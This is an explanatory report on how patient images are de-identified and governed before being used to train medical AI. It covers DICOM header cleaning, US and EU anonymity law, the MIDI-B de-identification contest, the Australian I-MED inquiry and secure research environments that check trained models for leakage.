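# Patient images used to train medical AI: anonymisation, demographic data and rules on secondary use

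## What a medical image file contains and when the law counts it as anonymous

Medical AI systems learn from the scans, X-rays, tissue slides and photographs that hospitals take to care for patients. Developers use these images mainly to build diagnostic models, which are AI systems that estimate from a medical image which diseases are present. This is a secondary use of the images, meaning a use of health data for anything other than the care for which staff collected it. Before the images reach a developer, someone normally de-identifies them by removing or altering any information that could identify the patients. Some risk of identification may remain. How much remains depends first on what the files contain, which includes much more than the image itself.

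A recent case in New York shows how much information can point to a patient even without a name. On 5 November 2026 Weill Cornell Medicine, an academic medical centre, published a notice about radiology research at its own site. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that unnamed individuals had entered patient information from two imaging sites into AI tools, without the patients' permission and against the centre's privacy policies. 葉 (2026) dates the entries to 10–20 June in a Taiwanese news report, *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*. The centre found out on 6 September. It then suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and said it had found no sign of misuse.

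The data entered into the tools included medical record numbers, accession numbers (the number a hospital gives to each imaging exam), dates and times, the names of facilities and doctors, diagnoses, treatment plans and past procedures. They did not include patients' names, addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers or financial details. Anyone with a login to the hospital's records could identify a patient from the medical record number. An outsider would have to work harder, but a rare diagnosis and an exam at a known place and time could be enough for a colleague or ex-husband to recognise the patient. Whether data are anonymous therefore depends on who is looking and how much effort they would make, and American and European law handle that differently.

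### One chest X-ray, from archive to training set

An X-ray machine saves a chest X-ray as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, which joins the picture to a header of data fields. The file goes to the hospital's image archive, while the radiologist's report is usually kept in a separate system. When a research team later wants chest X-rays to train a model, a data manager copies them out of the archive. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (Nikolov, Amorim and colleagues, 2025), a guide for a data programme of the US National Institutes of Health, describes the typical layout of such copies on disk, with a folder for each patient, named with the patient ID, and inside it a folder for each exam, named with the accession number. The folder path therefore contains two of the identifiers from the Weill Cornell case, which are visible without opening a file.

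The header holds most of the obvious identifiers. Each field has a numeric tag, and *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of (0010,0010) for the patient's name and (0010,0030) for the birth date. Other fields hold the patient ID, the hospital, the referring doctor and the time of the exam. The header also contains demographic metadata, including age, sex and sometimes ethnicity, which developers need to check whether a model works equally well for everyone. For an X-ray, developers also want to keep the view position and the side of the body, though Nikolov and colleagues warn that hospitals often code both incorrectly.

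Software can clean the standard fields fairly reliably, because everyone knows what they should contain. Free-text fields such as Additional Patient History are harder, because a technologist may have typed anything into them. Manufacturers also add private fields whose contents the standard does not define, so a hospital may not know what is in them. The equipment also assigns a unique identifier to every exam, series and file, a long string of digits that can be looked up in the archive.

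The picture itself is a grid of grey values, and a modern chest X-ray usually has little writing on it beyond a marker for left or right. Ultrasound machines, however, may print the patient's name and birth date into the frame. Cleaning the header does not remove this burned-in text, so removing it takes software that finds and reads text inside images. Anatomy can also identify a patient. Someone can reconstruct a face from a CT or MRI scan of the head, which is why Nikolov and colleagues include "defacing", the blurring or removal of facial features, in their workflow. Chest images show ribs, old fractures and perhaps a pacemaker, and experiments are needed to determine whether those are enough to identify a patient.

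The written report accompanies the image because developers often take their training labels from it. If the radiologist wrote "small left pleural effusion", the image gets that label. A report can name the patient and both doctors, give the dates of earlier scans, and mention an event a workmate would recognise, such as a fall from scaffolding in March. 葉's news report includes an example of how much free text can reveal. An employee at Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, a mental health facility in Washington State, used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that included names, diagnoses and medication. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients.

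Nikolov and colleagues recommend a seven-stage workflow that ends with de-identification. It comes last because the earlier stages check that every file has a patient ID, that the IDs agree across a series, and that dates and demographic details make sense. A team that skips these checks may join one patient's scan to another's history. But this order leaves an identifiable copy outside the clinical archive for most of the process, and a shortcut in handling that copy exposes far more than the finished training set would.

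### De-identified, pseudonymised, anonymised

By the end of this process, our chest X-ray has a new patient code, new unique identifiers, shifted dates, cleaned text and usually the same picture. Pei and colleagues ran a contest in 2024 for software that does this work, and each team had to submit tables pairing every old identifier with its replacement so that the organisers could score the result. Hospitals often keep a similar table so that they can add next year's X-ray to the right patient's series, or call the patient back if a researcher spots a tumour.

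As long as such a table exists, the X-ray is pseudonymised, meaning that codes have replaced the identifiers but someone could still link the codes back to the person. Anonymised data are data that the law no longer treats as being about an identifiable person. "De-identified" is a looser term that describes only what somebody has done to the file, and many de-identified files are not anonymised. People in the field often use these terms carelessly. *Recital 26, the Digital Omnibus and why deidentification statements are becoming inevitable*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, treats "pseudonymized" and "deidentified" as the same thing. The article also argues that most data sets described as anonymous by their owners are really pseudonymised.

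### Two American routes

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits what hospitals may do with patient records. Once data meet the rule's standard for de-identification, the rule no longer applies, and the hospital can share the data without asking the patients. A hospital can meet the standard in two ways.

Safe Harbor is a checklist. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier:

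- names, and places smaller than a state (the first three digits of most postcodes may stay);
- all parts of dates about the patient except the year, and ages over 89;
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle and device serial numbers, web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs or comparable images;
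- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what is left could identify someone. The Weill Cornell data don't meet the list's requirements because they include record numbers, exam dates and accession numbers, which are unique codes. The doctors' names could have stayed, because the list covers patients and their relatives, employers and household members, but not the hospital's own staff.

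Expert Determination replaces the list with a specialist's judgement. Someone with knowledge of statistical methods must find that the risk is "very small" that the expected recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document how they reached that conclusion. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small". The method gives hospitals flexibility. For example, an expert might let real exam dates stay in the data for a study of how fast a disease progresses, based on who will receive the data and what other information that recipient could obtain.

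Most people prefer the checklist because anyone can verify that a field is empty, but compliance is only loosely connected to the risk of re-identification. Re-identification means working out which person a de-identified record belongs to. Pei and colleagues scored the contest entries against Safe Harbor, the DICOM standard's confidentiality profile and the practices of a large cancer image archive, and described all of these as "proxies for the real-world risk of re-identification, which is indeterminable". Safe Harbor is least useful for the image itself. The last item on its list, any unique characteristic, could in principle cover the shape of someone's rib cage, yet hospitals share chest X-rays as de-identified with the ribs visible.

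HIPAA also lets a hospital keep a code for linking records back to patients, provided that the code is not derived from patient information and the hospital does not share the key. The coded X-ray can therefore be fully de-identified in New York but still be personal data when a hospital in Paris holds it.

### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a test for anonymity instead of listing identifiers to remove. It applies to personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26 in its preamble, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them, or single them out, by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A purely theoretical chance does not count. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU Court of Justice added that a means is not reasonably likely to be used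 if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate effort.

This test raises the question of who must be reasonably likely to use the means of identification, since the hospital has the table and the developer doesn't. The Court of Justice ruled on this question on 4 September 2025 in a non-medical case, C-413/23 P. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment had a code on it, and only the Board could link the codes to the people who had commented. Some of those people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in EU institutions, sided with them. The EU's General Court then annulled the Supervisor's decision, finding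 that he had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

The Court of Justice set that ruling aside and sent the case back. It partly agreed with the Board, holding that coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If the coding and other safeguards stop a recipient from identifying people, including by cross-checking against other sources, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the organisation that collects the data must tell people, at the time of collection, who will receive their data. For that organisation the data are personal, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone.

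The same reasoning can be applied to a hospital in the Board's position and an AI developer in Deloitte's. The developer's copy of the coded X-rays may fall outside the GDPR if the developer has no realistic way to identify the patients. The hospital still has to inform the patients and needs a legal basis for the transfer. *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (privacyworld.blog, 2026) makes the point about the legal basis, and adds that a merely theoretical possibility of re-identification should weigh in favour of allowing the transfer.

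The analogy is imperfect because a medical image, unlike a shareholder's comment, records the patient's body. A developer who already holds another scan of the same patient might match the two, and then the developer's lack of the key would do little to protect the patient. Imaging researchers have begun to take the judgment into account. Festag (2026) cites it in *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis*, a paper on replacing real photographs of the iris with synthetic ones. It is also disputed whether a model trained on the X-rays can itself be personal data.

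### The proposed change to the EU definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published on 19 November 2025, would add a sentence to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the wording quoted by privacyworld.blog, information would not be personal data for every organisation merely because one organisation can identify the person. This would matter a lot for medical images. According to Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, recipients who cannot identify anyone could potentially use coded data without restriction, including for AI training, and receive it outside the EU without the usual contractual safeguards.

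The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus package on 10 February 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they objected to what the new definition would mean for pseudonymised data, and that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Ten days after the opinion, a compromise draft from the member states dropped the new definition, as IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported.

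The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, which appears in the Council's drafts as a new Article 29a. According to an explanatory paper from the Council, the article would move parts of Recital 26 from the preamble into the binding text. It would also have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, give an opinion on when coding effectively prevents others from identifying people. A draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added a paragraph on coded data passed to a third party who can identify the patient. That paragraph is especially relevant to anyone planning to pool images from several hospitals.

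The law has not changed yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) noted in October that negotiations start only when the European Parliament has agreed its position. By then, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, which the campaign group noyb analysed for its *Ranking* (2026). On 17 November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. EU leaders had asked for a deal before the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. For now, the old definition and the September 2025 judgment apply to European hospitals.

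### Exposure and unfair treatment

All of these tests address only the risk that someone learns whose scan it is, and therefore what is wrong with that person. Patients and groups can also be treated unfairly. An insurer could run a diagnostic model on applicants' X-rays and reject those who look ill, or a model could miss disease more often in women than in men. Even perfect anonymity in the training set would not prevent these harms, because they do not depend on anyone knowing whose images trained the model.

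There are three competing views on what to do. The first is that hospitals should remove identifiers thoroughly and then share the images, because the remaining risk of exposure is small, the medical benefit is large, and Australia's privacy regulator accepted this kind of de-identification in the case of the radiology company I-MED. The second is that no method of removing identifiers is reliable enough, so developers should work with the images where they are held and take away only results or model updates. The third is that the law should focus on how people use images and models, whoever holds them, because a ban on a discriminatory use also protects patients whose data were never in the training set.

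## The case for removing identifiers and then sharing the images

A diagnostic model needs more images than one hospital can usually supply. Farahani and Klinger write in *NCI Workshop Addresses Current Challenges in De-Identifying Medical Images*, on the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) website, that imaging AI depends largely on substantial amounts of data. Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Redaction to Restoration* that training on small or noisy datasets makes models harder to reproduce and less likely to work on new patients.

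Open collections also let outsiders check reported results. If a company reports that its model finds 95% of the lung nodules in a public collection, a rival or a sceptical radiologist can download the same scans and repeat the test. The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), which the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS) runs at NCI's direction, states that its goal is to make data public "to increase transparency and reproducibility in cancer imaging research".

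People use the archive heavily. Rutherford (2023), presenting TCIA's tools at a National Cancer Institute (NCI) workshop, reported that the archive held 80 million radiology images from 70,000 people, totalling 31 terabytes, and that users downloaded 250 terabytes a month, about eight times that amount. UAMS counted almost 500 academic papers that used the archive's data in roughly its first seven years. NCI's *Powering Cancer Research* now lists 287 datasets. NCI also runs the Imaging Data Commons, a cloud service that gives what its *CRDC Insights* (2026) calls "unrestricted access" to cancer images.

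The argument also holds that patients lose very little. Someone who downloads a well-cleaned scan learns only that an unidentified person had a tumour of a certain size. The people who write the cleaning rules admit that some risk remains. A note in part 15 of the DICOM standard, DICOM (2026), gives the example of an attacker who already has the original images and matches their pixels to the public copies. Such an attacker would already have got into the hospital's files. The note adds that the probability and impact "may be deemed to be negligible".

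There is also a case for having one specialist archive remove the identifiers. Rutherford, Nolan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* that most research groups have no good way to verify that identifiers are gone, and rely on spot checks or a tool's default settings. In an April newsletter, The Cancer Imaging Archive (2026) offered researchers de-identification, curation and hosting as a service. A hospital that would otherwise clean its own files, perhaps for the first time, can hand most of the job to people who do it regularly.

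### From the hospital to the public server

The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA) starts the cleaning before any file leaves the hospital. It gives the submitting team a program called the Clinical Trial Processor, which makes a first pass through the headers. According to Rutherford and colleagues, this pass deals with just over 800 of about 1,300 standard fields, including the patient's name, ID and birth date, so the archive's staff never see those original values.

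The hospital then encrypts the files and sends them to the Cancer Imaging Archive in Arkansas. The archive holds them in quarantine, where staff treat them as if they still identified patients. Curators run further checks with a second program, Posda, and inspect all header values and pixel data themselves. They move the files to a separate public server only after these checks.

### What the DICOM profile does to each field

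Both passes follow the confidentiality profile in part 15 of the DICOM standard. Other programmes use it too, including the one in the June 2026 draft from EDRN (2026), NCI's Early Detection Research Network. The profile is essentially a very long table with a row for each risky field and a letter code for what to do with it:

- X: remove the field.
- Z: blank it, or put in a dummy value.
- D: put in a dummy value, because the file would be invalid with the field empty.
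- K: keep it.
- C: clean it, meaning replace the contents with something of similar meaning that identifies nobody.
- U: replace a unique identifier with a new one, the same way in every related file.

Some rows combine codes. The hospital's name is coded X/Z/D, so the software removes the field if that type of image allows it, blanks it if not, and uses a dummy value only if the field can't be left blank.

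A data manager can add any of a dozen options to this basic profile, and an option overrides the basic instruction. The basic profile blanks the patient's sex and removes the age, but the Retain Patient Characteristics option keeps both, along with height, weight, smoking status and ethnic group. Rutherford and colleagues list five options that TCIA applies. The archive keeps patient characteristics, keeps private fields that it knows to be safe, shifts dates instead of deleting them, and cleans both free text and text burned into the images. It keeps body weight partly because researchers need it to calculate how strongly a tumour takes up the tracer in a PET scan.

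Here is how the basic profile with those five options would treat an invented chest X-ray.

| Field | Before | Action | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's Name | MARLOW^EDITH | replace | CHX-0412 |
| Patient ID | 40718823 | replace | CHX-0412 |
| Patient's Birth Date | 14 March 1951 | blank | (empty) |
| Patient's Sex | F | keep | F |
| Patient's Age | 74 | keep | 74 |
| Accession Number | 25031804471 | blank | (empty) |
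| Study Date | 18 March 2025 | shift | 26 October 2024 |
| Institution Name | Vale Road Hospital | remove | (no field) |
| Referring Physician's Name | OKAFOR^DANIEL | blank | (empty) |
| Study Description | CHEST PA for Dr Okafor | clean | CHEST PA |
| Additional Patient History | Cough 3 weeks, ex-smoker, call daughter Ruth on 555-0142 | clean | Cough 3 weeks, ex-smoker |
| Study Instance UID | 2.999.1.4471.20250318 | replace | 2.999.7.0412.60377185 |
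| View Position | PA | keep | PA |
| Private field, known to hold an exposure setting | 412 | keep | 412 |
| Private field, contents undocumented | EM-40718823 | remove | (no field) |
| Burned-in text | E MARLOW 14/03/51 | cover | (plain rectangle) |

A researcher can still use this file, which shows a front-view chest X-ray of a 74-year-old woman, a former smoker with a three-week cough. If Mrs Marlow had been 93, the software would also have had to hide her exact age to meet Safe Harbor.

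**Consistent replacement.** Mrs Marlow's next X-ray must also be labelled CHX-0412, or the two images will seem to come from different patients. Jiang, Xie and Wan (2025), in *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge*, used a lookup table for patient IDs. For the long unique identifiers they used a hash, which turns any input into a scrambled number and always gives the same number for the same input. They joined the first 19 digits of the hash to a prefix containing the patient's new number, so that images from two patients were unlikely to get the same identifier.

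Hashing is weak when the input is easy to guess. An attacker with a list of surnames can hash each one and look for matches, so the DICOM profile advises against unencrypted hashes. If someone may need to recover the original values later, the profile recommends storing them in an encrypted block inside the file.

**Date shifting** moves every date for one patient by the same amount. In the table the shift is 143 days, so a follow-up X-ray on 29 April 2025 would move to 7 December 2024 and the gap between the exams would stay at 42 days. Jiang and colleagues drew a random number between 1 and 365 for each of 322 patients, subtracted that many days, and left the time of day unchanged. Pei and colleagues explain that the number should differ from patient to patient because a single shift for everyone would be easier to work out.

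To find identifiers in free text, Jiang and colleagues wrote 53 search patterns for things like phone numbers, dates and clinic names, and looked for names after words such as "at" and "by". Patterns like these sometimes delete useful text and sometimes miss identifiers. Pei and colleagues give an example from the contest, in which one team's software shortened the study description "BREAST^ROUTINE for MASS for 311-25-3722" to "BREAST^ROUTINE for 311-25-3722". It deleted the medical reason for the scan and kept the number that looks like a Social Security number.

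The cautious choice is to delete all private fields, which are the ones the manufacturer added, but some of them hold scanner settings that researchers want. TCIA has instead spent years recording each private field it finds and whether it kept, changed or removed that field, and it publishes the list. Contestants told Pei and colleagues that private fields were their biggest difficulty and that TCIA's list helped a lot.

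Text-recognition software finds text burned into an image, decides whether it identifies anyone, and covers it. This is slow. Jiang and colleagues needed almost 42 hours for 29,660 images, and 99% of that time was spent on the pixels. It also used to be quite unreliable. Kline and colleagues cite earlier systems with success rates of 65% and 89.2%, and a newer one, combining text detection with a large language model, that caught about 99.9% of cases containing identifiers and about 96% of the individual identifiers. The newer system was tested partly on images derived from the MIDI set, described below. *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection* (2025) explains that those images are hard because each can contain up to 41 pieces of text, and usually has between 10 and 30.

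Covering text also damages the picture underneath. Kline and colleagues propose filling the gap with plausible anatomy from a generative model, so that a diagnostic model does not learn to react to black boxes. The filled area would show invented tissue, which seems harmless in a corner of the frame but less harmless over a lung.

Hospitals no longer need to write their own software to remove identifiers. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) publishes a desktop program for clinicians that imports studies from the hospital archive, removes text burned into the images, blurs faces in head scans, and processes many studies in one run.

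### How often the software gets it wrong

Cleaning software is hard to test because nobody can publish real patients' identifiers as test material. Rutherford and colleagues therefore put invented identifiers into images that TCIA had already cleaned. They used logs of leaks that the archive's curators had caught in the past to choose where to put them. They generated the people with software but used real street addresses, because some cleaning tools can spot fake ones. They recorded each insertion in an answer key, along with the action that would undo it. The MIDI dataset has 53,581 images of 538 patients.

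Pei and colleagues used it for their 2024 contest, MIDI-B. Eighty people registered and ten teams finished. Each team had one attempt at the final test, which covered 322 patients and required 581,265 actions. Teams got between 97.91% and 99.93% of the actions right, or roughly 21,000 errors per million actions for the weakest team and 700 for the best.

Many of those errors exposed no identifying information, because a team lost as many points for deleting a harmless scanner setting as for leaving a name in a header. The table below splits the errors of five teams. "Left in" counts header text that should have been removed, visible burned-in text, unshifted dates and unchanged unique identifiers. "Lost or inconsistent" counts deleted or blanked data, altered pixels and identifiers that no longer match from file to file. The last column covers only errors on items that Pei and colleagues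 classified under the Safe Harbor list.

| Place | Score | All errors | Left in | Lost or inconsistent | Safe Harbor items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 99.93% | 433 | 156 | 277 | 27 |
| 2nd | 99.92% | 487 | 332 | 155 | 9 |
| 3rd | 99.91% | 518 | 105 | 413 | 7 |
| 6th | 99.68% | 1,883 | 1,341 | 542 | 58 |
| 10th | 97.91% | 12,115 | 387 | 11,728 | 237 |

The teams' ranking is a poor guide to how well they protected patients' privacy. The last team made 28 times as many errors as the winner but left in only about two and a half times as much information that should have been removed. More than half of its errors, 7,019, were unique identifiers that did not match its own replacement table, which inconveniences researchers but does not endanger patients. The sixth-placed team left in far more than the last team, though 1,100 of its errors were in private fields that TCIA's curators remove,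 and many of those may not have identified anyone.

The winning team did worst on burned-in text, failing 11 of the 15 checks, while four other teams passed them all. The test had 581,265 checks in total, so these 15 barely affected the score. When Pei and colleagues recalculated the results with equal weight for each of the ten kinds of action, the winner dropped to 92.39% and eighth place. They say that the contest greatly underweighted burned-in text and that 15 checks are too few to judge any team on. Their examples of failures include an image where the software covered the surname but left the first name, and another where it mistook the label "SEMI-UPRIGHT" for personal information.

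The third-placed team's seven Safe Harbor errors would have exposed an identifier for at most 7 of the 322 patients, or about 2%. The winner's 27 errors would have affected at most 27 patients, or about 8%. These figures are for software alone, on files seeded with far more traps than an ordinary collection would contain, and at TCIA a human reviewer would check the files afterwards. But some of the text left in and counted under other headings could also help identify a patient, so the true shares could be higher.

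There are other reasons to be cautious about the scores. All the text was in English, and the teams tuned their software on a practice set built in the same way as the final one. Jiang and colleagues warn that their method might do worse on other data. The scoring script checked that dates had changed but not that they had moved together, so a team could have scrambled a patient's timeline without penalty. The answer key also reflects TCIA's own habits, including judgement calls on private fields, so a high score shows close agreement with experienced curators.

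### The report beside the image

The radiologist's report is usually longer than the free text in a header. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) in Erlangen, Germany, tested how well software removes identifiers from longer clinical text. They ran 15 detection programs, eight of them large language models, on 400 German discharge letters from cardiology. The letters were already de-identified, so the team first inserted invented names and other identifiers. They then replaced every word that any of 13 programs flagged, either with a realistic substitute such as another name or with a label such as "person".

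The software left one of 2,800 mentions of people in clear text. When other identifiers, such as places and organisations, are included, 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one, affecting 13.3% of the patients. The team deliberately left dates unaltered and says they would need to be shifted before a real release.

Removing identifiers thoroughly also alters some harmless text. When any of 13 programs could flag a word, the software changed about 13% of the words that identified nobody. In a related test using all 15 programs, a tool that extracts medications from the letters scored 0.346 instead of 0.371, a small but real loss. *Morpheus* (2026), a test of a cleaning program for Greek clinical text, reports a much smaller loss of 2.82%, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because the Greek test counted only selected clinical terms and the German one counted every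 word.

When the software misses a name, realistic substitutes hide it better than labels do. The real name stands out in a letter where every other name has become "person", but a reader can't tell it apart from plausible fakes. Maier and colleagues tried to undo the substitution by matching how often each fake name appeared against a public list of common names, and they identified nobody.

They also tested whether the words around a name could show that two documents concerned the same person, which is called linkage. The discharge letters were a weak test, since the attack succeeded in only 2.73% of cases even on the original text. Emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron were a better test. The attack picked the right person 72% of the time in the original emails and 0.93% of the time after replacement, or 3.94% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. When the team replaced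 only words that at least two programs had flagged, the number of names left in clear text rose from 152 to 1,816 and linkage rose fivefold. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, a newsletter article about the preprint, advises hospitals to "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement". Recall is the share of identifiers that the software finds.

These results support sharing reports, with two reservations. Discharge letters differ from radiology reports, so the error rates may not carry over from one to the other. Even a low error rate could also leave many people identifiable in a large collection. If one report in 400 still named someone, a collection of 30 million reports would contain 75,000 of them. The true rate could be several times higher or far lower, because one failure in 400 is too little data to estimate it precisely.

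Hospitals that worry about sending text to an outside service can remove identifiers from it on their own computers. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes a system that does this and can also replace dates and ages with less identifying values that keep their clinical meaning.

### I-MED and the Australian regulator

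I-MED is Australia's largest diagnostic imaging network, with 250 clinics and over 6 million procedures a year. Between April 2020 and January 2022 it gave fewer than 30 million patient studies, and a similar number of written reports, to Annalise.ai, a company it had set up jointly with the AI developer Harrison.ai. A study is one imaging session, which may contain many pictures. Annalise.ai used the data to train a diagnostic model, and nobody told the patients or asked for their consent.

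Press reports made the arrangement public on 19 September 2024. The next day the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) began preliminary inquiries, which ran until April 2025. I-MED argued that it had de-identified the data so thoroughly that they were no longer personal information, so it had no duty to notify patients or get their consent.

The OAIC found that I-MED had processed the data in six steps before handing them over:

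1. It separated the patient data from the underlying dataset.
2. It scanned the records with text-recognition software.
3. It hashed patient IDs and other unique identifiers with one technique, and names, addresses and phone numbers with another.
4. It moved dates to a random date within a set number of years.
5. It merged some fields into large groups, so that unusual patients would not stand out.
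6. It blacked out any text inside a scan or within 10% of its boundary.

The sixth step is blunter than anything in the MIDI-B contest, where teams lost points for covering harmless text. I-MED accepted losing labels and annotations to reduce the risk of leaving a name on an image. The third step is harder to judge because the OAIC's published account does not specify whether a secret key protected the hashes, and a name hashed without one is easy to guess.

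I-MED's contract also barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. The company had to store the data in a secure environment and tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake.

Annalise.ai did receive some identifiable material. It reported what the OAIC calls "a very small number of instances" in which de-identification had failed, and the companies then deleted or cleaned the material. The OAIC gives no exact number, and its description covers only the failures that Annalise.ai noticed and reported. OAIC staff looked at sample scans and other data and found nothing identifiable, but I-MED and Annalise.ai had supplied the samples.

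On 31 July 2025 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, published her conclusion that the data were no longer personal information under Australia's Privacy Act, because I-MED had made the risk of re-identification low enough and had sound governance in place. She described the errors as relatively minor, closed the inquiries and presented the case as an example of good privacy practice.

Supporters of sharing sometimes overlook the limits of this finding. The Commissioner never opened a formal investigation but kept the right to start one. She also states that her report is not an endorsement of I-MED's practices or an assurance that the company complies with the rest of the law.

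The I-MED decision supports sharing carefully cleaned images with a restricted recipient much more strongly than it supports putting the same images on an open server, mainly because of the contract. Under the OAIC's guidance, information counts as de-identified when the risk of re-identification is very low "in the relevant release context". In this case, the recipient was one known company that had promised not to publish the data or identify anyone. A public archive cannot control who downloads its files or which other records they hold.

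## The case for keeping the images in place and limiting what leaves

An open archive cannot take back a scan once people have downloaded it. The anonymisation must therefore withstand every matching technique and outside record that may become available later, and critics of open sharing think that no anonymisation can. In Pei and colleagues' contest, even the best software left identifiers behind. Software that removed them all would still leave the anatomy, which a diagnostic model needs and which someone with another scan of the same patient might be able to match.

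On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board opened a consultation on draft anonymisation guidelines, which *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren et al., 2026) examines from a technical point of view. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it, so a low average error rate is not enough. Whether a dataset is anonymous can also depend on who has access. A hospital that knows its users and controls what else they can bring in is much better placed to meet the standard than an archive that anyone can use.

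On this view, the hospital keeps the images, or passes them to a public body with similar controls, and only checked results or protected models are released. Researchers may also get better data, because cleaning images for public release shifts dates, covers parts of the picture and sometimes deletes the reason for the scan. Data inside a controlled system need not be anonymous, so a team can use the real dates and the full report if its project needs them.

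### Inside a secure processing environment

A secure processing environment is a controlled computer system where approved users analyse data they cannot download. In Britain it is usually called a "trusted research environment". Many operators follow the Five Safes scheme, judging the project, people, data, setting and outputs separately and then weighing them together.

Suppose a university team wants to use 200,000 chest X-rays to train a model to detect collapsed lungs. It submits a description of the project, and reviewers decide whether the purpose justifies access. Under the European Health Data Space, the EU's 2025 regulation on reusing health data, the public body in charge issues a permit and may give access only through a secure processing environment. Only people named in the permit can log in, and the system records what they do.

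The team sees the images on screen and runs its code on the operator's machines, with as much computing power as the operator allows. It cannot copy files out. It needs permission to bring in outside data, which makes it much harder to match the scans against another source. If the researchers at Weill Cornell had been able to open patient records only inside such a system, they could not have pasted them into outside AI tools.

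TEHDAS2, a joint European project preparing for the regulation, has published a manual for users, *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (2025). The project has also published technical specifications that set out the minimum security features and allow the public body to buy the environment as a service.

When the team wants to export a result, the request goes to an airlock, a review that every output must pass before it leaves. For tables and graphs this is routine. A checker who is independent of the team applies rules of thumb, such as a minimum number of patients behind each figure. If a table shows that one woman in her twenties at one hospital had a rare tumour, the checker sends it back and the team merges some age groups.

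### Checking a model with millions of weights

A trained model doesn't fit this routine. An ordinary image classifier can have 50 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they contain patient information. They may well do, since Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) show in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* that diagnostic models retain information about individual training patients. A dishonest researcher could also hide data in the weights, according to *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data*.

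Operators were slow to work out how to handle the release of trained models. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reports on interviews with 14 British and 6 foreign environments, none of which had a mature process for checking models. Some operators still refuse to release any models. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to linked data from long-running population studies, had a policy in May 2026 that no AI model may leave under any circumstances.

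Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health and social data, is less strict. Applicants fill in a questionnaire about how they built the model and what they will use it for. The answers can show obvious risks, such as a huge model trained on a few hundred patients, but they don't measure how much patient information the model reveals.

Staff can test whether a model leaks information about its training images by attacking it themselves before anyone outside gets it. Before training, they set aside a random group of patients and withhold those images from the team building the model. After training, they run a membership inference test, which uses the model's answers to guess whether a given image was in the training set. If the test flags the training images more often than the ones set aside, the model leaks. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*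 (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free software package that runs such tests after training and also warns about risky settings beforehand.

A test that finds no leakage can still miss exposed images. Brännvall and colleagues work through a test on 1,000 training images that wrongly flags one image in every thousand. One flag is then likely by chance, so it takes at least four to count as a sign of leakage. For the test to reach four reliably, about seven of the 1,000 images must be exposed if the attack catches every exposed image, or about 67 if it catches one in ten. A test on 100,000 images can detect a much smaller exposed share, 0.036%, but that is still 36 images.

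The draft European guidelines require the risk to be insignificant for each person, so a test that can overlook seven people in a thousand isn't enough to show that a model meets the requirement. This limitation is the weakest point in the case for output checks. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate their methods first on models with known leaks, as laboratories do with diagnostic tests, and to report what the test could have missed. They also want separate results for the most exposed patients, because an average can hide their risk. The tests have to happen before the operator deletes the training images, because the comparison can't be done without them.

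An operator can keep the model on its own server and let outsiders send it images, so that the weights are not released. It can then limit the number of queries, return only a label such as "pneumonia", and shut the service down if someone publishes a better attack. A determined user can get around a query limit by opening many accounts. In campaigns to copy commercial AI models, users ran more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

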